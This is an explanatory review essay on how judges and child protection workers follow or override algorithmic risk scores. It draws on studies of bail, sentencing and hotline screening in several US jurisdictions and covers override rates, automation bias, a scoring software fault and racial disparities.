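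A judge might notice from the printouts that the tool gives a lot of weight to youth and pending charges, and start doing the same in cases without a printout. The trial would then find little difference between cases with and without printouts, even though the scores had changed decisions in both. Or a judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore the scores because they are missing in half the cases.

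Raji and Liu concentrate on this second possibility. In one of their models, a judge becomes more willing to follow a recommendation as the share of cases with a score rises:

chance of following a recommendation the judge disagrees with = b + a × share of cases with a score

Here b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the tool, and a is how much familiarity adds to it. If b is 10 percent and a is 40 percent, the judge defers to the tool 30 percent of the time when half the cases have scores, and 50 percent of the time when all of them do. If following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 20 percentage points, the increase would be 6 points in the trial but 10 points under full adoption.

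A trial that shows scores in half the cases could also exaggerate the effect of showing them in all. Judges may take each "high risk" warning seriously when they see only a few, but stop responding when they see them all day.

Imai and colleagues had tested for influence between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the share of cases with a score at about half, so it can't detect an effect of that share. They are right about the test, but they have no evidence that the Dane County judge behaved as their models assume. Their results come from simulated judges whose responses Raji and Liu chose. A better trial would give some judges scores in every case and other judges none, which would require many more judges.

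### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Even if scores change few decisions, judges could still use them well by following the good ones and rejecting the bad ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

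The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The judges' release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detention, so they did pay some attention to it.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the overrides helped by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the algorithm is better than the judge at picking whom to release. If the release rates differed, a harsh judge could look skilled just by releasing few people.

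Some of those 80 low scorers were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. The researchers therefore extrapolated from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with low scores, which give a good idea of how often such people fail.

The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges' choices added an average of 2.4 percentage points to the failure rate. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The judges kept 17 percent of defendants in jail, but the group they released was slightly riskier than defendants overall. Of the people released, 15.9 percent failed, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone.

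The figure for random choice is very uncertain, since the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent. The 90 percent figure is firmer, because it barely changes when the researchers use different methods of extrapolation, count only violent crimes or weight each failure by its cost to society.

Some judges may have knowingly released risky defendants out of mercy. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, so such a release would still be a mistake by that standard. Most judges also did worse than the algorithm within every group of defendants the researchers examined, such as younger and older people or those facing more and less serious charges. A general preference for some kinds of defendants is therefore an unlikely explanation, although judges may still have shown mercy in individual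 cases.

The study did not compare the same judges' decisions with and without scores, so it doesn't show that the scores made judges worse. Its findings also seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the recommendations were wrong more often than the judge. One likely reason is that Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants, whereas the Dane County recommendations also depended on where local officials had set the cut-offs.

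### What the better judges did

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. The data are too noisy to identify them all, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The researchers call the second group "high-skill", though it may include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and treated the facts it counts, such as prior arrests, similarly. They differed in how they used information the tool leaves out. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted failure. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, even though both facts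 predicted failure.

The weaker judges also required money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The report did not show what a defendant could afford, so judges who set an amount had to guess whether it would keep the person in jail. The better judges relied more on conditions such as supervision, drug and alcohol treatment, or an order to stay away from the victim.

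The weaker and better judges also appeared to react differently to alarming cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points for the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant, but it is large enough to matter if it is real.

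Angelova and colleagues treat this as a failure to filter out irrelevant information. Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, because a judge who has just seen another judge's release go badly wrong may think more about the blame they could face themselves. In that case, some of the better judges may be less afraid of blame rather than better at prediction.

Experience, political party, sex and race did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges. A court therefore couldn't easily choose in advance which judges to trust with overrides. It could instead measure their results over time, since judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second.

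### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges can lawfully consider more than risk at sentencing, so overriding a risk score there is harder to call a mistake. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time.

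A defendant's age, marital status and job all predicted whether judges would be more lenient than the tool advised. Youth is the clearest example, because it raises the risk score but many judges consider it a reason for leniency. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool, so the overrides partly protected them.

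Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. The discretion that let judges be lenient with young people therefore also left room for racial bias, and forcing judges to follow the tool would have restricted both the leniency and the bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature wanted roughly this tradeoff, so when judges overrode the recommendations, they undid part of a policy choice as well as correcting predictions.

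### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

A risk tool can have almost no influence on judges, as happened in Pennsylvania. In 2010 the legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool for judges, and the commission introduced it in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

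The tool adds up points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions, but judges never see the total. An earlier version would have shown them the score and how the defendant compared with others. The commission removed both after more than 100 mostly hostile public comments, many about racial bias. In the final version, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is in between.

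"Additional Information" is a recommendation to consider ordering a pre-sentence report, which describes the defendant's background. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find people who could safely avoid prison. But judges already had fixed habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half of the judges said the reports weren't useful, often because the judges could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.

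A report can also take 60 days or more. A low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend longer in jail waiting for the report than serving the sentence. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Many judges didn't know how the tool worked, or even that it existed. One called a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used it. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

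About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity. Others were concerned about racial bias or said experienced judges didn't need such help. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges in general don't like being told what to do, but none of them thought this was true of themselves.

Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool because the commission had built something they didn't need, weakened it further in response to critics and then failed to tell them about it. She argues that distrust of algorithms was not the main reason, since most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing and a small majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a case. Even the four who were enthusiastic about other risk tools had little use for this one.

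This is convincing, and the commission's own data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but they were probably more interested in the tool than the rest, so actual use may be even lower.

Pruss goes further and uses the case as part of an argument for abolishing risk tools, because they cost a lot and have shown little benefit. The Pennsylvania evidence is too narrow to support abolition. The judges ignored two words that could mean either "unusually safe" or "unusually dangerous", which is little evidence of what they would do with a clear score.

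### Resistance to being watched

In other courts, judges and prosecutors have resisted risk tools that they felt threatened by. Pruss describes fieldwork in which the sociologist Angèle Christin studied legal professionals who used a pretrial risk tool, and Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used predictive software. Both groups feared that managers would use the technology to monitor their work and limit their discretion. They responded by stalling or by manipulating the data until it was useless.

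A tool's official purpose can therefore be a poor guide to what happens after a court adopts it. When a manager introduces a score to inform decisions, the people who receive it may see it as a way to monitor them. Pruss found little of this in Pennsylvania, where nobody was using the tool to monitor judges, so fear of surveillance can't explain every case of resistance.

Supervision can also lead officials to follow the scores, as it seems to have done at ICE. If a court published each judge's override rate, some judges would probably follow the scores more closely, while others might look for ways to change the inputs.

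### Modest effects and the laboratory results

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find modest effects, based on studies like these. They also find no sign that judges use scores as a shortcut, and suggest that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's first conclusion is reasonable, but some of their evidence shows a larger effect than they imply. They cite a 2019 review of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk tools were associated with lower rates of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If courts would otherwise lock up 50 of every 100 defendants, that ratio means they would lock up about 39. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but 11 fewer people in every 100 is a large change. The better reason to discount it is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

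Their conclusion about automation bias is harder to support. The average effect can be small even when a judge follows some wrong scores and rejects some right ones. Angelova and colleagues provide good evidence that judges reject sound advice. To learn how often judges accept bad advice, researchers would need to look at cases where the score was clearly wrong, and the Dane County trial was not designed to do that.

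Fogliato and colleagues found that scores change people's yes-or-no predictions much less than their risk ratings. This may explain why the results above seem to conflict with the laboratory experiments in which a score moved people's ratings by about two points on a ten-point scale. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

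Judges may also base their decisions on something other than the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study of bail in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple rule that used only two factors best accounted for three quarters of the participants' bail decisions. A judge who uses a shortcut like this has little need for a score. Where judges follow the prosecutor's recommendation, a score might have more influence on bail if the prosecutor saw it first.

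### Small averages and large effects

A small average effect can also occur when judges use scores only occasionally. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and decides 900 of them from the charge and criminal record, without considering the score. In the other 100, which are close, the judge consults the score and changes 30 decisions, releasing 16 people who would have stayed in jail and detaining 14 who would have gone home. The total number released rises by only two.

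If 100 of 1,000 defendants are close cases, and a risk score changes the decision in 30 of them, 16 to release and 14 to detention, the overall detention rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A trial as small as the one in Dane County would almost certainly miss that change. It could easily miss even the 3-point change that would result if all 30 decisions moved in the same direction. Albright's estimate that a recommendation raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in Kentucky applies to close cases like these, so it is compatible with modest effects overall.

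The early Dane County figures suggest that risk scores may have affected decisions about women and men differently. Among women, the share who got a signature bond rose from 79.1 percent without a score to 83.8 percent with one. Among men, it fell from 73.6 to 71.8 percent. The two changes nearly cancel out in the total. Imai and colleagues call their evidence of a difference between the sexes only suggestive, and chance could explain both changes. The later analysis found no significant effect on error rates for either sex.

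The evidence for this pattern is stronger in studies that looked directly at overrides. Judges in Virginia treated young defendants leniently and Black defendants harshly. Pruss cites earlier research on Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. Much of this would not be visible in an average over all defendants.

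Researchers could study selective use more directly by asking judges to mark each case as clear or close, then randomly choosing which cases get a score. If scores changed decisions in many of the close cases and almost none of the clear ones, a small overall effect would not be evidence that judges were ignoring the scores.

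## How child protection workers use scores when screening reports

Child protection workers, like judges, often override risk scores, but they usually know much more about the case than a bail judge does. When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, workers decide whether to investigate the family or dismiss the report. Researchers have most closely studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016.

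### From the phone call to the decision

When a teacher, relative or other worried person calls Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in county records and assesses the danger to the children. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which include reports of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. These discretionary reports made up 79 percent of the total in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

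The screener runs the tool after gathering the facts. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who make a recommendation before running the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who use the score to reach their recommendation. In either case, a supervisor then reads the file, which includes the score, and makes the final decision.

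The first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018, drew on records such as earlier reports, criminal history, and use of public mental health services and welfare. One model estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw only the highest of these scores. Neither outcome measures abuse directly, because foster care depends partly on what officials decide and a second report depends on who is watching the family.

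If any child had a foster care score of 18 or more, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label. The county then had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the label and documented the reasons. The label covered 26 percent of the children in discretionary reports, according to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

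The second version added an opposite default, preselecting dismissal when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults and "do so regularly", according to the county's report, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

Estimates of how often workers override the mandatory label differ. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors dismissed the reports on 21 percent of the children with the label. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers dismissed 34 percent of the reports that displayed it. The higher figure is probably more accurate. When the same team received corrected records, it found that the data behind the lower figure overstated how often the county investigated. Both figures are far above the rate at which immigration officers rejected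 recommendations to detain.

### When the displayed score was wrong

For more than a year after the tool's introduction, a software fault made some of its scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. Running that test as an experiment would be unethical, because it would mean displaying false scores for real children.

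The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 discretionary reports, and most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. If workers had simply followed the display, two reports that both displayed a 13 would have had the same chance of an investigation, even if one of them should have displayed a 19. The approximate figures for reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15 were very different:

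| Displayed score | Reports investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | 30% | 15% |

The last column is a useful check because the caseworkers who visit families don't see the score, according to Kawakami and colleagues. These caseworkers offered services to most of the families whose scores were too low, so the screeners' extra concern about these families seems to have been justified.

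Workers were also less likely to investigate a report when it displayed the mandatory label by mistake. They investigated 57 percent of those reports, compared with 66 percent of all reports that displayed the label. They investigated reports that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

This is good evidence against strong automation bias in this office. The workers had information that contradicted the score, and they often acted on it. Wrong scores may still have done harm. Workers investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with about 45 percent of families in all discretionary reports. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, since the correct score for a report that displayed an 18 may have been 17, so the number of investigations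 the mistake caused is unknown.

Workers also seem to have been better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same score. They may have feared making a visible error, since missing a child in danger is much worse for a worker than sending a colleague on a wasted visit. But many of the inflated scores may have been only a point or two too high, which would leave little to catch.

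Another reason for caution is that the recalculated scores could include information that arrived after the decision, such as a change in which adult the file named as the perpetrator. If investigations uncovered such facts, the recalculated scores would rise for the families that workers had chosen to investigate, making the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

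The tool had more effect on which families the county investigated than on how many. Before the county introduced it, workers investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for its mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such reports. The share of all reports they investigated stayed near 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for.

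### What workers knew that the model didn't use

The workers could avoid the effects of the fault without noticing it, because they could read the correct records on another screen and the screener had spoken to the caller. A worker who saw three earlier reports in the records would worry about the family even if the tool had counted none.

In July 2021, Cheng, Kawakami and their colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in the Allegheny office. They saw workers use details that no county database contained. In one case that a screener described, the score seemed to be high because of the father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a visiting relative. Screeners also discounted long strings of reports when they believed that separated parents were reporting each other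 to win a custody fight. The current version of the tool accounts for the allegation only by its broad type, such as "neglect".

Cheng and colleagues observed a screener handle a report that a judge had ordered after a teenager's juvenile court hearing. The family had many earlier reports, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the boy was already in custody and investigating his home would not help him. The family may well have been high risk, as the score indicated, but that had little to do with whether a visit would help.

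Workers' corrections were less reliable when based on guesses about how the tool worked. The county told workers little about this because it worried that they would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted, so workers experimented, for example by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Some concluded that adding people to a report always raised the score, but more children lowered it. A worker who discounts a high score because the family has many children is therefore mistaken. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the facts, which made the tool seem unreliable.

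De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers coped well with the fault partly because they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. By 2021, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. Workers who learned the job with the tool may be less practiced at judging the raw records, but the study of the fault was done too early to test this.

### Pressure to agree

The Allegheny workers could disagree with the tool, but several felt that they shouldn't do so too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some workers believed they had exceeded one in certain months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure that most reports with this label led to an investigation.

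Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. One described helping a screener with a report that had a high score but no immediate safety concern, and said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Process accountability can fail in this way when superiors mainly check whether people followed the tool.

Having to write explanations added to the pressure on workers. The tool's designers wanted the explanations to make workers stop and think, and to collect comments about wrong scores. Workers found writing them tedious and doubted that anyone used them. The replies they did get were often explanations of why the score was right, and some workers stopped commenting.

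Supervisors also felt pressure from caseworkers, who complained about investigations that seemed pointless. Supervisors couldn't easily explain that a score had led to a visit, because caseworkers never saw the scores. In one case, a supervisor dismissed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work.

Accounts from 13 people aren't enough to measure how many decisions the pressure changed. But workers also said they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. If they are right, the independence that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in the first months may have weakened since, even though the workers' formal right to override the tool hasn't changed.

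### Overrides and the racial gap

Overrides can widen racial gaps, as they did among Kentucky judges. Cheng and colleagues argue that in Allegheny they did the opposite. They compared the workers' decisions with an imaginary policy under which the county would investigate every child with a score of at least 15 and dismiss the rest. These are the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues for the share of children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated, or would have investigated:

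| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The difference between the tool and the workers doesn't depend on using 15 as the cut-off. If the county had investigated only the children with the mandatory label, the racial gap would still have been 11.7 points. So an agency that replaced its workers with this tool would probably have investigated Black families more disproportionately than the workers did.

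It is less clear that the workers were correcting the tool. The tool-only policy was hypothetical, and the gap in real decisions was almost the same before and after the county introduced the tool. Disagreement for any reason can also shrink a gap. If workers had followed the tool for half of the children and tossed a coin for the rest, the gap would have fallen from 17.9 points to about 9 without anyone correcting the tool, because a coin toss gives both groups the same odds.

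The interviews suggest that workers did better than chance. Most of them thought the tool scored families who relied on public services too high, because those families leave more records than families with private therapists. Black families in the county were more likely to have such records, so discounting the records would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consider race, by asking whether bias had led someone to make the report.

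A smaller gap could mean that workers missed some Black children who needed help, so it isn't necessarily a better result. The accuracy figures don't show whether it was. In the original data, the tool alone made the right decision 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 46.5 percent for the workers. In the corrected data, the workers were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, and the researchers no longer claim that either was more accurate. A decision to investigate counted as right if the child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report within two months. The workers were mostly asking whether the child was safe at the time, not trying to predict those outcomes.

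*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment outside Allegheny, gives more direct evidence about displaying a score because it compares decisions made with and without one. Access to the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may lead workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. The score itself may have helped in the experiment, whereas in Allegheny workers' disagreement with the score seems to have mattered more.

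### Caseworker meetings in Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers deciding real cases. Unlike interviews, the transcripts don't depend on what workers remember and are willing to say. They cover 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which workers discussed 207 incoming reports for an average of about 12 minutes each.

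The Douglas County tool also uses a scale from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. These teams discussed the family's history and the allegation and reached a provisional decision before they opened the score.

When a very high or very low score matched their decision, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view. Caseworkers paid little attention to middling scores. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless because the team had to either investigate or dismiss a report.

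Part of the trouble was that the caseworkers discussed only the score and ignored the percentages next to it. One team was unsure about a report and found its score of 8 equally indecisive. They read the 8 as halfway between safe and dangerous, but the score was closer to a rank. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, so an 8 indicated low risk. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35 percent chance.

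When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, caseworkers usually looked for flaws in the score. They sometimes guessed the score before hearing it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8, and a colleague called that a fair guess before revealing that the score was 15. The first caseworker said, "Yeah, I'm gonna stick with 8," after checking that the family's history wasn't too bad.

Caseworkers usually explained scores they disagreed with by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked the details of the current report. They were right that the tool didn't use the current allegation, so it couldn't account for a new injury. But some also blamed a parent's criminal record, which the tool didn't use. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already investigated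 them.

Only two teams changed their decision after seeing a score, both toward investigating. One had planned to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse but took another look at some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. The other saw a score of 20 in a sexual abuse case and arranged for colleagues to talk to the family. In the larger trial, according to Eiermann and colleagues, scores also made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but did not make them less likely to dismiss low-risk ones.

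Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions in the transcripts, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The sample is too small for much confidence, and their estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation. A true absence of any link would also be a little odd, because if the scores and the team's decisions both track risk reasonably well, they should agree fairly often even if neither influences the other.

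The transcripts come from one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts are still the closest view of officials reacting to scores in real cases. The caseworkers reacted much less than participants in the online experiments, who moved their own ratings a long way toward a score. This may be partly because the caseworkers had just defended their answers in front of colleagues before they saw the score. Fogliato and colleagues found that scores still influenced online participants who answered first, but those participants hadn't had to defend their answers.

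The scores seem to have mattered more in Allegheny than in Douglas County. Allegheny set a default decision for its highest scores, required written reasons for departing from it and reviewed the overrides every month. Douglas County told its caseworkers that the score didn't require any particular action. The tools, staff and research methods also differed, so these policies may not explain the difference, but the comparison fits the evidence from Kentucky and ICE that what an agency attaches to a score can matter more than the score itself.

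### Why screening a report differs from setting bail

Child protection workers who doubt a score can discuss it with colleagues, whereas a bail judge on the phone decides alone. In Allegheny County, workers talked through hard cases across their cubicles, and at least two people read each file. In Douglas County, though, colleagues sometimes helped each other find reasons to dismiss a score that may have been right.

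Hotline workers can also get more information than judges. A hotline worker can call the person who made the report and ask another question, while a Kentucky judge hears a few minutes of facts that someone else has collected. The Allegheny workers' success in resisting wrong scores is therefore weak evidence that a judge would do the same in a bail call, since the judge may have no other source that shows the missing conviction.

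A screening decision is less final than a decision to jail someone. An investigation begins with a visit, and the caseworker may close the matter soon afterwards. If the county dismisses a report, someone may call again. But investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, as Grimon and Mills point out, and a child may die after a report is dismissed.

Needless investigations are also easier to identify than needless detentions. In the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, 56 percent of investigations after Allegheny introduced its tool ended without services or a link to an open case. Some of those investigations were reasonable precautions, but the agency learns what the caseworker found, and supervisors hear complaints about the needless ones. Judges rarely get such feedback about the people they detain.
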